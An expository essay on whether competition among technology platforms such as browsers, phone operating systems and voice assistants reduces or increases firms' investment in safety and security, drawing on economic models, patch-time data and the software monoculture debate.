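# Consumer Platform Competition and Safety Investment in Technology Firms

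## What platform competition is and what counts as safety investment

Platform competition is the contest between technology firms for the users of products that other products build on, such as web browsers, phone operating systems and voice assistants. Safety investment is the money, staff, time or features those firms give up to keep the products from hurting people, letting intruders in or breaking down. One view is that competition makes firms release products early and postpone careful work, while the opposing view is that it makes them careful because their users can leave. The history of consumer software has examples that support both views, and companies that build AI models now compete for users in some of the same ways.

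### Platforms and how they make money

*Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (Arce, 2019) describes a technology platform as connecting users with the developers of complementary products. Windows is the standard example. People want it because it runs their programs, and software firms write programs for it because people have it. More loosely, the word also covers products that simply connect users with one another, such as messaging services.

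A platform has more than one group of customers and can charge them differently. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) defines these markets by how trade responds to two fees, *b* for the buyer and *s* for the seller, that a platform charges on each transaction. If the volume of trade depends only on the total, *b* + *s*, the market is one-sided. Value-added tax works like this, since the shop price adjusts whichever party formally pays. If moving a dollar from one fee to the other changes the volume of trade while the total stays the same, the market is two-sided, and the platform has a reason to choose the split carefully. Firms in two-sided markets commonly earn little or lose money on one side and recover their costs from the other.

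Competition also drives prices toward the cost of one more copy, which for software is about zero, as Anderson (2020) explains in *Economics*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* used to cost $1,600 for 32 volumes; Microsoft then sold its Encarta encyclopedia for $49.95, and Wikipedia is free. A firm that gives its product away has to make its money from advertising or from sales in a related market. The maker of a free browser therefore cannot charge more for a safer one. Extra safety work pays only if it brings in users, keeps them, or spares the firm a later cost.

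### Network effects and switching costs

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or build for it. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) distinguishes direct effects (a telephone is more useful when more people have one) from indirect effects (more owners of a machine attract more software for it). Either kind can make a market tip toward one network, because people join the network they expect to win and their joining makes it win.

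A switching cost is what a user loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival. Anderson's example is a firm that has paid $15,000 for Microsoft Office, or $150 for each of its 100 staff. The firm will switch if installing a free alternative, retraining everyone and converting the files would cost less than $15,000, but if it would cost more, Microsoft can raise its price. Presumably Microsoft could also let quality slip, which is the only one of the two options available when a product is free. A product's loyal users are those who will stay with it whatever happens to its safety, because of habit, switching costs or ignorance. A firm with many loyal users has less to fear from a rival with a better security record.

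Network effects, switching costs and the low cost of making extra copies together favour a single dominant platform. Yet Android and iOS have coexisted for years, as have Windows and macOS. Arce suggests that security is part of the reason. Attackers prefer platforms with many users, so in his model a platform's defences depend on how many people use it, which can offset the advantages of size.

### Four things called competition

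People who say that competition helps or harms safety may mean different things by "competition." They may mean the number of rivals or how easily users can switch between them. These are separate, because even if browsers and phones each have only a handful of suppliers, a person can install a second browser in minutes, while changing phones can mean buying apps again. They may also mean the threat that a new firm will enter the market, or a race to be first, in which firms fight for users now in order to keep them later.

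These can pull safety investment in opposite directions. Vives (2008), in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, models firms that spend money to cut their costs, and extends the results to spending on quality. Adding firms tends to lower what each one spends. Making their products closer substitutes raises it, provided that average demand for each product does not shrink. Making entry cheaper brings in more firms and lowers spending per product. The intuition is that a firm with a smaller share has fewer sales over which to spread a fixed expense, whereas close substitutes mean that a small improvement wins over many customers. (The second effect needs customers who can recognise the improvement, and with safety that is often in doubt.)

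The threat of entry can also protect a dominant firm. Klemperer points out that if everyone believes a firm like Microsoft could win back any customers it lost, everyone may rationally choose Microsoft even though it never supplies high quality. Microsoft's ability to enter deters rivals without Microsoft having to do so.

Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) describes how firms race for power over customers who will later find it hard to leave, using introductory offers and price wars early on. This "competition for the market" can be fiercer than ordinary competition, but it can also end, and the winner then faces hardly any competition. Anderson bases his explanation of insecure software on this kind of race.

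### Safety, security, reliability and privacy

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions of reliability, safety and security in computing. Reliability is continuity of correct service, so a voice assistant that sets the alarm every time is reliable. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and their surroundings, so a phone with a battery that catches fire is unsafe even if it worked perfectly until then. Security means that unauthorised people cannot read information, alter it, or stop authorised people from using the system. A browser that lets a malicious web page install a program is insecure, and the flaw that the page exploits is called a vulnerability.

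Privacy is harder to define. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a US government framework now under revision, links it to autonomy, identity and dignity, and to people's control over facts about themselves. A smart speaker that records conversations without its owner's consent violates privacy even if no attacker is involved. Privacy therefore fits awkwardly with the other three, particularly where the maker earns money from the data. Privacy work counts as safety investment when it prevents harm or intrusion.

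Improving one of the four can worsen another, and NIST warns that such trade-offs are usual. An assistant that refuses every medical question will give no dangerous medical advice, but it will also fail many people with simple questions about aspirin.

### Crowding out is a comparison

Crowding out occurs when a firm invests less in safety than it would have under weaker competition. Nobody can observe what the firm would have invested, so all the evidence is indirect, such as comparisons of a firm before and after a rival arrived, or of similar firms in markets with more and fewer rivals.

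The definition leaves out any underinvestment that competition did not cause. For example, a hypothetical browser maker spends $10 million a year on security and would spend $14 million if it had no serious rival. The right figure, counting everyone's losses from attacks, is $20 million. Crowding out accounts for $4 million of the $10 million shortfall, and the other $6 million would be missing even without a serious rival. If the firm would instead spend $8 million without a serious rival, competition has raised its safety investment by $2 million, but it still spends only half of what society would want.

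Some safety investment would be missing even without competition, for the well-known reason that customers are less willing to pay for security that protects other people. Anderson and Moore's survey *Information Security Economics* compares connecting an insecure computer to the internet to burning coal, because the neighbours bear some of the harm. It cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a consumer might well pay $20 for anti-virus software to stop a virus from wiping her own disk, but is less likely to pay it to stop her machine from joining an attack on Amazon's website. A monopolist's customers reason the same way, so a firm's neglect of security is not enough to prove that competition caused it.

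### How to measure it

Avižienis and colleagues saw no consensus on how to measure security or dependability, and Anderson and Moore write that even the vendor may not know how secure its software is. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures.

Staff and budget are the measures closest to the definition of safety investment, but they measure inputs, not results. Anderson and Moore report that British banks, which could generally blame customers for card fraud, spent more on security than American banks but suffered more fraud. Security spending can also protect someone other than the user. Anderson relays Peter Gutmann's point that Microsoft put far more effort into protecting premium video than into protecting people's credit card numbers. Security budgets also omit some of the largest investments. In early 2002, Bill Gates halted development until Microsoft's engineers had taken a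 course in secure coding, and what the company gave up was mostly development time.

Time spent testing has a similar weakness as a measure of safety investment. By the early 2000s Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers, yet the insecurity of Windows was then the hot topic in the field. Hours of testing also don't indicate whether a firm will hold back a release when the tests go badly.

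Patch time is the number of days between a vendor learning of a vulnerability and releasing a fix. Statistical studies use it because researchers can often calculate it from public records. It doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities there were or whether users installed the fix. Many people who find vulnerabilities set a disclosure deadline, after which they publish the details whether or not a fix exists, so a quick patch may be due more to the deadline than to the vendor's priorities.

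One way around the first problem is to count the days on which users were exposed. The journalist Brian Krebs did this for 2006. TaoSecurity's *Brian Krebs on Internet Explorer Vulnerability Window* (2007) quotes his finding that attack code for known, unpatched critical flaws in Internet Explorer versions before 7 was publicly available for 284 days of that year. The figure for Firefox was nine days. iTnews's *Internet Explorer 'unsafe' for 284 days in 2006* (2007) reports that criminals were using unpatched flaws in Internet Explorer to steal personal and financial data on at least 98 days. Much of the gap between the browsers must be Microsoft's doing, but roughly 80% of internet users had Internet Explorer, which gave attackers more reason to write code against it.

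For phones, the obvious measure of safety investment is the support period, the number of years for which a maker promises security updates. It is easy to compare between brands, but a maker that promises a long support period can still release updates late or infrequently.

Prices are another way to gauge security. Firms pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws to them, while an exploit price is what a buyer pays for a working attack. According to Anderson, attacks that exploit iPhone flaws unknown to Apple can sell for $1 million or more. In 2019, Apple announced bounties of up to $1 million. A high exploit price suggests that usable flaws are hard to find, but it may equally reflect demand from governments with large budgets whose targets use iPhones.

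Incidents, meaning actual break-ins, injuries and failures, are what everyone ultimately cares about, but they are a poor basis for comparing firms. Popularity can attract attacks, as it did in the 2000s, when malware writers mostly targeted Windows rather than Mac or Linux because there were more Windows machines to infect. A careless firm can also go years without a serious incident if that kind of incident is rare.

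### A hundred quick patches or ten slow ones

Suppose two firms make the same kind of product. In one year, the first learns of 100 vulnerabilities and patches each in 10 days. The second ships cleaner code and learns of only 10, but takes 60 days to patch each. The first firm patches six times as fast, but the second has a tenth as many flaws. Multiplying the number of flaws by the days each stays open gives 1,000 flaw-days for the first firm and 600 for the second.

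An open flaw does no damage, though, until somebody has a working attack. Suppose attackers need *t* days from the moment the vendor learns of the flaw. For *t* up to 10, the dangerous flaw-days are 100 × (10 − *t*) at the first firm and 10 × (60 − *t*) at the second. The two are equal at *t* = 4.4 or so. If attackers are slower than that, the quick patcher is the safer choice, and at ten days its users are in no danger at all, provided they install every patch at once, while the second firm still has 500 dangerous flaw-days. If attackers are faster, the cleaner code wins. (All this treats every flaw as equally serious, which is false.)

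Attackers have become much faster. Google's analysts measured an average of 63 days between the release of a patch and the first exploitation in 2018, and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the latest estimate as −7 days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch is released. These figures count from the patch's release and cover only exploited flaws, so they cannot be used directly in the formula, but they weaken the case for shipping early and patching fast.

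If a new rival turned the second firm into the first, the firm would cut testing before release, get its product out sooner, and move the testers to a patching team, all on the same budget. Its patch time would drop from 60 days to 10. In a study that relied on patch time, competition would appear to have made the product safer, even though flaw-days had risen by two thirds.

### The three contests

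Most of the historical evidence comes from three markets. Browsers appear twice in the table because Internet Explorer had almost no competition between the two periods listed.

| Contest | Years | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Browsers, first race | 1995 to about 2001 | Netscape Navigator, Microsoft's Internet Explorer |
| Browsers, second race | from 2004 | Internet Explorer, Mozilla's Firefox, Google's Chrome (from 2008) |
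| Phone operating systems | from 2007 | Apple's iOS, Google's Android (from 2008) |
| Voice assistants | from 2011 | Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa (from 2014), Google Assistant (from 2016) |

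## The argument that competition crowds out safety

The case against competition concerns a firm that is fighting for users and has a product nearly ready to release. It has five premises:

1. Speed pays: a firm that reaches users earlier keeps more of them.
2. Safety costs speed or features.
3. Users cannot see safety, so they do not reward it.
4. Faults can be fixed later at modest cost.
5. Others bear part of the harm when something goes wrong.

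The conclusion is that firms competing for users invest less in safety than they would if competition were weaker. All five premises appear in some form in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), though economists have worked out the third and fourth in more detail.

### Speed pays

Anderson argues that platform markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a firm that wants to dominate has to enter early. When software developers came to believe that the PC would outsell the Mac, they wrote for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all, and the resulting feedback squeezed the Mac out of most markets.

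He also cites the result that a firm's customer base should be worth the total cost to those customers of switching to a competitor. If a million users would each lose $50 by switching, the firm that signs them up first has gained $50 million. A firm that spends three more months on testing may lose that $50 million to a rival.

Anderson explains this way what people called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it perfectly rational in many markets with network effects, though cynics attributed it to Bill Gates's character.

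The best objection is that being first is sometimes a disadvantage. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, model two identical firms deciding when to enter a growing market, where the innovator and the imitator face different costs. The firms may race to enter, or each may prefer to let the other go first. Waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain, and a firm waiting to copy a pioneer has plenty of time for testing. Networks can also grow slowly at first. By Anderson's account, credit cards took almost two decades to take off, so three months can hardly have mattered.

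### Safety costs speed or features

Testing takes time, but Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, puts more weight on the difficulty security creates for application developers. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security. Windows NT had access controls, which restrict what each program may do, but most applications ran with an administrator's powers, so the controls were often irrelevant. Enforcing them would have made work harder for application developers, whom a successful platform courts even more than it courts users. On this view, Windows was insecure mainly because Microsoft had to win developers over from the Mac and IBM's OS/2, rather than because its engineers were careless.

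There is also some evidence on the effects of time pressure. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017), a study of urgent patches in Firefox, cites an analysis of 50 of the most popular games on Steam, which found that games with rapid release cycles had a higher proportion of urgent patches than games with traditional ones. This may mean that hurried releases contain more serious faults, but developers who release often may also be quicker to issue fixes.

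Some safety measures require very little of developers, which counts against this premise. Anderson himself supposes that half of a product's security-critical bugs might be stack overflows, a type of memory error, and that a new compiler could perhaps remove them all. Buyers may also accept the restrictions. *Economics* describes iPhone owners as paying more and getting better security but less choice, partly because of Apple's strict app store rules. Those rules evidently haven't stopped developers from writing for the iPhone.

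### Users cannot see safety

Suppose a used-car market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, known as lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who think the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come up for sale, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) made this example famous, and the figures are Anderson's.

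If quality varies continuously, the market can disappear. Akerlof assumes that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at 3/2 times its quality. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth 3/2 × *p*/2 = 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. Nobody trades at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

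A software firm, unlike the owner of a used car, can choose how good to make its product. Akerlof argues that when buyers judge quality by an average, the returns to good quality go mostly to the whole group of sellers. Anderson's figures illustrate this if buyers always pay the average value and every car has to be sold. Turning one lemon into a good car adds $2,000 to the total value of the 200 cars, raising the average by $10. If the repair costs $800 and each car has a different seller, the seller who pays for it gets $10 back. A seller who owned all 200 cars would get back $2,000 and would make the repair. So would either of two sellers with 100 cars each, who would get back $1,000.

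Phones and browsers have a handful of large suppliers, so this dilution should be fairly mild. A more serious problem is that users may never learn even how safe these products are on average, in which case nobody will pay extra for safety, however many sellers there are.

The usual reply to the lemons argument is that markets develop ways around the problem. Akerlof lists guarantees, licences and brand names, and points out that disappointed customers can retaliate against a brand by buying less from it in future. Platforms have some of the best-known brands in the world. But users can retaliate only if they know whom to blame, and someone whose password has been stolen often can't tell which program was at fault. Outside testers could help, but they have incentives of their own. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of products, the vendor pays for the evaluation,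 and Anderson complains that vendors shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

Reputation also has to be worth protecting. Orosel et al. (2011) summarise Klein and Leffler's argument that a firm will keep up quality that buyers can't check in advance only if its price is above its average cost, because it then has future profits to lose. Free entry tends to compete those profits away. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, considers firms competing for market share, which can win customers from rivals by credibly promising high quality at a low enough price. But the low price reduces the profit that made the promise credible. Competition can therefore harm safety even when firms are not rushing.

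### Faults can be fixed later

*Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that can release a buggy program early and invest in patching it later. A patch costs about as much to write for a thousand users as for a hundred million, so the cost per user falls as the market grows, whereas a carmaker that recalls a model has to pay for every car. In a larger market, the firm therefore has reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch later. Early release and investment in patching reinforce each other, because a firm that is good at patching has less reason to delay release.

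Arora and colleagues then add a second firm. The firm whose product is worth more to customers always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, and it invests more in patching.

This model is the closest to a formal version of the crowding-out argument, but it supports only part of the conclusion. Patching is also safety investment, so the firm may just be moving its spending from before the release to after it. The monopolist in the model also releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Some of the hurry a rival causes is therefore an improvement, since users get a useful product sooner.

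Early release can even help find bugs. August and Niculescu (2013) quote Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who in 2002 credited users' error reports with helping to eliminate more than half of all Office XP errors through one service pack. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a model in which testing continues after release. In that model, a product can come out earlier and with more bugs, yet fail less often for users over its lifetime.

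All this assumes that the patches work and that people install them. Hurley (2022), in a report on faulty updates, cites a VMware patch from October 2021 that attackers could bypass. Even a good patch may miss some copies of the flawed code. *The Attack of the Clones* used Symantec's data to follow updates to ten applications on real machines. It warns that a computer's default program for opening a type of file can stay vulnerable even after the program's vendor has adopted automatic updates.

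Anderson has a more basic reason to doubt that repair can catch up with attackers. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, apparently an arithmetic error.) The outlook for real software is better than this. *Economics* cites a study of the OpenBSD operating system in which the rate of newly disclosed vulnerabilities fell over six years, though that is a long time to be exposed.

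The crowding-out argument requires only that the firm expects patches to satisfy its customers. If patches satisfy customers without protecting them, the firm has the same reason to ship early, and the result is worse.

### Others bear part of the harm

Anderson puts Varian's point about anti-virus software more starkly: people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to keep those computers from being used to attack strangers. Varian (2000) makes the same point about universities in the newspaper column *Managing Online Security Risks*. Vandals had taken over machines on poorly protected campus networks and used them to shut down Yahoo. This was a nuisance for the universities, but others bore most of the cost.

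These examples are about the owners of computers, and vendors are even further removed from the damage. In TechRadar's interview *Security and your mother's Linux box*, Anderson says that vendors lack a proper incentive to ship good software because "the vendors don't pay the cost of failure; we do". A race for the market makes it more tempting to leave security work to users. *Economics* gives the example of SSL, the encryption system that browsers adopted in the mid-1990s, while Netscape and Microsoft were fighting for the market. SSL left users to decide whether to trust a website's certificate, and phishing followed. A competing system would have required banks to issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online, which was too expensive.

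The premise could become false, because the division of harm depends on law and on how firms sell software. Varian wanted to put liability on whoever can best manage the risk, which for home computers meant the network operator, since the average user was "essentially clueless". Online services have already shifted some of the cost to vendors. *Patching the Cloud* notes that a vendor that runs the software for its customers bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one whose customers run it themselves. If vendors paid for all the harm, however, users would have less reason to be careful. Lam (2015) suggests that it may be desirable to encourage consumers as well as firms to invest in security.

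### Two firms and three months of testing

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Firms A and B have rival platforms ready, and each must either ship now or test for three more months. All figures are profits in millions of dollars.

- If both release at the same time, each earns 50.
- If one ships first, it permanently takes 30 from the other. This is the first-mover prize.
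- Shipping now brings a firm another 4 from three extra months of sales.
- Repairing faults after release costs a firm 14 more than finding them by testing.

Leaving the prize aside, then, a firm that ships now loses 10. In each cell of the table, A's profit comes first.

| | B tests | B ships now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| **A ships now** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If firm B tests, firm A earns 70 by shipping and 50 by testing. If B ships, A earns 40 by shipping and 20 by testing. A therefore does better by shipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both ship and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had tested. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. The firms could promise each other to test, but each would gain by breaking the promise.

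A monopolist serving the whole market would earn 100 if it tested. If it shipped now, it would gain 8 from extra sales but lose 14 on repairs, which leaves 94. It would therefore test, so in this example competition has crowded out three months of testing.

If the prize shrinks from 30 to 6, perhaps because users can switch easily, a firm that ships alone earns 46, less than the 50 it would earn by testing. If its rival ships, the firm earns 44 by testing and 40 by shipping. Both firms therefore test, even though they still compete for the same users. Testing becomes the better choice once the prize falls below 10. Better information could have the same effect if users switched to the later product when they saw that it was safer.

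Liability also works. Suppose the prize is 30 again and each untested product does 60 of harm to users and others, none of which firms have had to pay for. If a court makes firms pay for half the harm, shipping untested costs a firm another 30. If only one firm ships untested, it then earns 40 instead of 70, and if both do, each earns 10. Testing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. Making firms pay for any share above a third of the harm would be enough.

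In general, a firm ships early if

*F* > *C* + *sH*

where *F* is the first-mover prize, *C* is the firm's own net cost of shipping untested, *H* is the harm to others and *s* is the share of that harm the firm must pay. Speed pays when *F* is large. Cheap patches keep *C* small, and *s* is small when others bear the harm. If users can't see safety, the firm that ships early can keep its prize after the tested product arrives. The second premise is the reason there is a choice to make at all, since a firm that could test without delay would just do so.

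The argument works even if none of its premises is strictly true. Users may notice some dangers and courts may award some damages, but firms will still release products early if the reward is large enough.

### Which premises depend on a rival

| Premise | Does it hold for a monopolist? |
|---|---|
| Speed pays | Only in part: it gains earlier sales but has no rival to beat |
| Safety costs speed or features | Yes, though it has less need to court developers |
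| Users cannot see safety | Yes, though one large seller gains more from a better average |
| Faults can be fixed later | Yes |
| Others bear part of the harm | Yes |

Only the first premise depends mainly on having a rival, and the other four can also make a monopolist careless. If the market in the two-firm example were twice as large, three extra months of sales would earn the monopolist 16, while late repairs would still cost 14, so it too would ship without testing. Competing firms would also do so, but not because of competition. The journal version of *Sell First, Fix Later* has a similar result without any rival, in which a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist in physical goods with comparable costs, and then invests more in support.

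The argument supports a narrower claim than its conclusion. It gives good reason to expect less testing before release when firms race for users who will later find it hard to leave, but little reason to expect this when users can switch easily, because winning them early is then worth less. A third firm entering a settled market might do harm by reducing the profits that make a reputation worth protecting, but that is Klein and Leffler's argument and has nothing to do with speed.

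Monopoly would not necessarily make products safe. Mussa and Rosen found that a monopolist selling several grades of a product almost always gives a customer lower quality than competition would. In their model, customers can tell the grades apart, so the result applies best to kinds of safety that customers can see.

Windows shows how hard it can be to tell whether competition or monopoly made a product unsafe. In 2002 researchers were asking why Windows was so insecure when Microsoft had no real competitors. Anderson's answer was that a vendor racing for a market leaves security out until its position is safe, then tends to add the kind that makes it harder for customers to leave. Another possible answer is that Microsoft had little reason to improve security without a rival. If Anderson is right, products can stay unsafe for years after the race ends, and researchers who compare monopolies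 with competitive markets at a single date may wrongly blame monopoly.

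## The argument that rivalry raises safety

The case for competition is that if rival products are all free, no firm can win users by charging less, so firms have to compete on quality. Safety is part of quality, so they will spend money on it. A firm without rivals already has all the users it can get, and would gain nothing by making its product safer. If this is right, competition between free products raises safety investment.

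Web browsers are the obvious example. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) explains that in the 1990s people bought browsers or got them as part of a larger package. Browsers became free because search engines wanted the traffic. Most of a browser's revenue now comes from users' searches, so it loses revenue when users leave. More than a hundred browsers have entered the market since 1990, and Google promoted Chrome with the words "speed, simplicity and security".

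### Doubts about each step

Firms funded by advertising compete for people's time, and they can win it by making a product worse. *Addictive Platforms* models platforms that can make their services less worth joining but harder to put down. In this model, when attention is scarce, more competition lowers service quality because each platform tries to take attention from the others. This is a serious problem for the argument as applied to social networks, but less so for browsers, which people mostly use to get to something else.

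Users notice some kinds of quality, such as speed, more easily than safety. A firm with a fixed number of engineers might therefore respond to a new rival by moving some of them from security to speed. Jo's model excludes this possibility because it treats a browser's quality and its security as the same thing.

A firm without rivals may have other reasons to care about safety. A breach embarrasses it and leaves it with repairs to make, and if it charges for the product, it can charge more for a safer one. Gates's 2002 halt for security training came when Windows had hardly any competition. In some models, though, a monopolist behaves even worse than the argument requires. Arce describes one, by Lelarge, about protection against malware that spreads between users. If the protection is good, people can rely on their neighbours having it and not bother to get it themselves, so a monopolist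 sells more by keeping it poor.

### Jo's model

In Jo's model, *n* firms offer free products, and each chooses a level of security *s*. Reaching that level costs φ*s*²/2, so doubling it costs four times as much. Every user has exactly one browser and brings its maker revenue *a*. A share *b*ᵢ of all users is loyal to firm *i*, and *B* is the total share of loyal users across all firms. The remaining users, 1 − *B*, divide themselves among the firms in proportion to security. If two firms have levels of 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, they get two thirds and one third of these users. Firm *i*'s profit is

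πᵢ = *a*[*b*ᵢ + (1 − *B*)*s*ᵢ/Σ*s*] − φ*s*ᵢ²/2

where Σ*s* is the sum of all the firms' security levels.

The firm raises its security until a little more would cost as much as it brought in. Differentiating the profit with respect to *s*ᵢ gives the condition

*a*(1 − *B*)(Σ*s* − *s*ᵢ)/(Σ*s*)² = φ*s*ᵢ

The left side is the extra revenue and the right side is the extra cost. The firm's own loyal users, *b*ᵢ, have dropped out, because they bring in the same revenue whatever it does. All firms therefore face the same condition and choose the same level *s*, which makes Σ*s* equal to *ns*:

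*a*(1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*s*) = φ*s*

Multiplying both sides by *s*/φ and taking the square root gives

*s* = √((1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)*a*/(*n*²φ))

The table sets *a* and φ to 1 and assumes that there are no loyal users.

| Firms | Security of each product | Market share gained from 1% better security (percentage points) | Total spending by all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
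| 3 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Security peaks at two firms because a firm needs both rivals to take users from and a large enough share of its own for an improvement to matter. A single firm has no rivals. With ten firms, making a product 1% better adds a little under 1% to a share that is only a tenth of the market. In general, a 1% improvement raises a firm's market share by (1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*) percentage points, where *n* is the number of firms, and this gain is largest when *n* is 2.

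Jo concludes that security falls as the number of competitors grows, which is true from two firms upward. A third firm therefore crowds out a little of the others' investment, even though the model includes no time pressure. But users are far better off with ten firms than with one. Ten firms also spend more in total than two, though much of that spending is duplication, since a user benefits only from the security of the browser she has.

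The result that a single firm spends nothing on security depends on the assumptions that everyone needs a browser, so better security attracts no new users, and that breaches cost the firm nothing. A real monopolist would spend something, so the model probably exaggerates what the second firm adds.

### Users who stay whatever happens

If 60% of users are loyal, security with two firms falls from 0.50 to √(0.4 × 1/4), or 0.32. If 64% are loyal, it falls to 0.30, the same level that ten firms provide when no users are loyal. Users who are badly informed about security affect a firm's incentives in the same way as users who find switching difficult. Someone who can't see that a browser has become safer won't switch to it for that reason, so the firm earns nothing from her by improving it. Informing users could therefore matter as much as the number of firms.

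Jo models a dominant firm by assuming that its rivals have a negligible number of loyal users. The model predicts that security falls as the dominant firm's market share grows, which she tests with data on browser patches. The firm's small rivals choose the same low level of security because they cannot win over its loyal users, so the result is not simply that monopolists are lazy.

### One supplier and one flaw

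The best-known attack on a dominant supplier is *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Its seven authors, all security experts, wrote about Microsoft, whose Windows system had well over 90% of the consumer market. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft.

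Geer and colleagues make one argument about Microsoft's incentives. Its early releases gained so many users within days that rivals could not dislodge them, and it tied Office and Internet Explorer tightly to Windows, which made them hard to replace. They argue that this tying made the code much more complicated than necessary. They put Microsoft's operating systems at four to six times the size of competitors' and, assuming that complexity grows with the square of size, expected 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They extrapolated this figure from a rule of thumb and did not count the flaws.

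They also conceded that Microsoft had recently begun to delay products for security reasons, which fits badly with this claim. They took the delays as proof of its monopoly power, since it alone no longer needed to ship on time. If they were right, dominance had given Microsoft room to be careful, as the crowding-out argument predicts.

They also claimed that dominance exposes everyone to the same flaw. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because the next computer they reached usually ran the same software. Backup machines are no help if they have the same flaw. The experts therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

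Suppose that each operating system has an independent 10% chance every year of a flaw that lets a worm disable all the machines running that system. If everyone uses one system, there is a 10% chance of losing every machine. If the limit splits the machines evenly between two systems, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half the machines rises to 19%. On average, 10% of machines are lost either way, so the limit is worth having if a country can cope with losing half its computers but not all of them. None of this depends on how much the vendors spend on security. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit only Windows computers, but, as Jo points out, Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

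Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he writes that two systems are little better than one because a network using both is open to attacks on either, and that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know each less well. In Geer and Aucsmith's exchange *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith compares the problem to running an airline, which buys few types of aircraft to save on maintenance even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. A dominant vendor can also supply some diversity itself. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. This gave Geer, who had lost his job at the consulting firm @Stake after the 2003 report, a sense of "total vindication".

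Another reply is that a large firm can afford more security. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, accept much of this. An antivirus company with more users sees new malware sooner, and Gmail can use reports from its many users to block spam. In finance, smaller firms suffer larger direct losses from security incidents, possibly because they invest less in absolute terms. But a firm that can afford security may have little reason to buy it. The monopolist in Jo's model collects all the revenue in the market and spends none of it on security. Large providers also attract more attacks, so even a strong defence may eventually fail.

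Of the two claims in the 2003 report, the one about shared flaws is much better supported than the one about incentives.

### When the product has a price

*A Model of Information Security and Competition* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2024) compares free products with paid ones. In the model, two firms each choose what share of their vulnerabilities to fix, and attackers prefer the firm with more users. A breach harms both the firm and its customers. Some customers can see how secure each product is, and the rest ignore the risk.

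The percentages below are the shares of vulnerabilities that a firm fixes when advertising revenue per user is 2, there are no network effects and the model's other parameters are all 1. In this case, a firm without a rival serves as many users as each of the two competitors. The best share for society is 60%.

| | No user can see security | Every user can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Free product, one firm | 50% | 50% |
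| Free product, two firms | 50% | 65% |
| Priced product, one firm | 50% | 60% |
| Priced product, two firms | 40% | 33% |

When products are free, competition from a rival raises security, but only if some users can see how secure the products are. Firms can then invest more than the best amount, because each invests partly to take users from the other. When firms charge for their products, a rival lowers security instead. A monopolist whose customers can see security charges them for it and so provides the best amount.

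Two firms that charge do worse because they hold back on security to avoid a price war. A firm that cuts its price and wins customers becomes a bigger target, which puts off customers who understand the risk. Price cuts therefore win fewer customers, and both firms can keep their prices up. Better security makes a large firm less dangerous to join, so price cuts become effective again. It also reduces the breach costs that each extra customer brings, which gives the firm another reason to cut its price.

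A third firm can help because each firm's security then has less influence on its rivals' prices. Two is therefore the best number of firms in Jo's model, where products are free, but it can be a bad number when firms charge for their products. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) reach a similar result for firms that look after clients' capital and data in financial markets. Competing providers charge lower fees and invest less in security than a single platform would, but clients still prefer to have several providers.

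### Four conditions

Even for free products, the argument works only if users can see how safe a product is, can tell whose fault a failure was, can switch, and have a safer rival to switch to.

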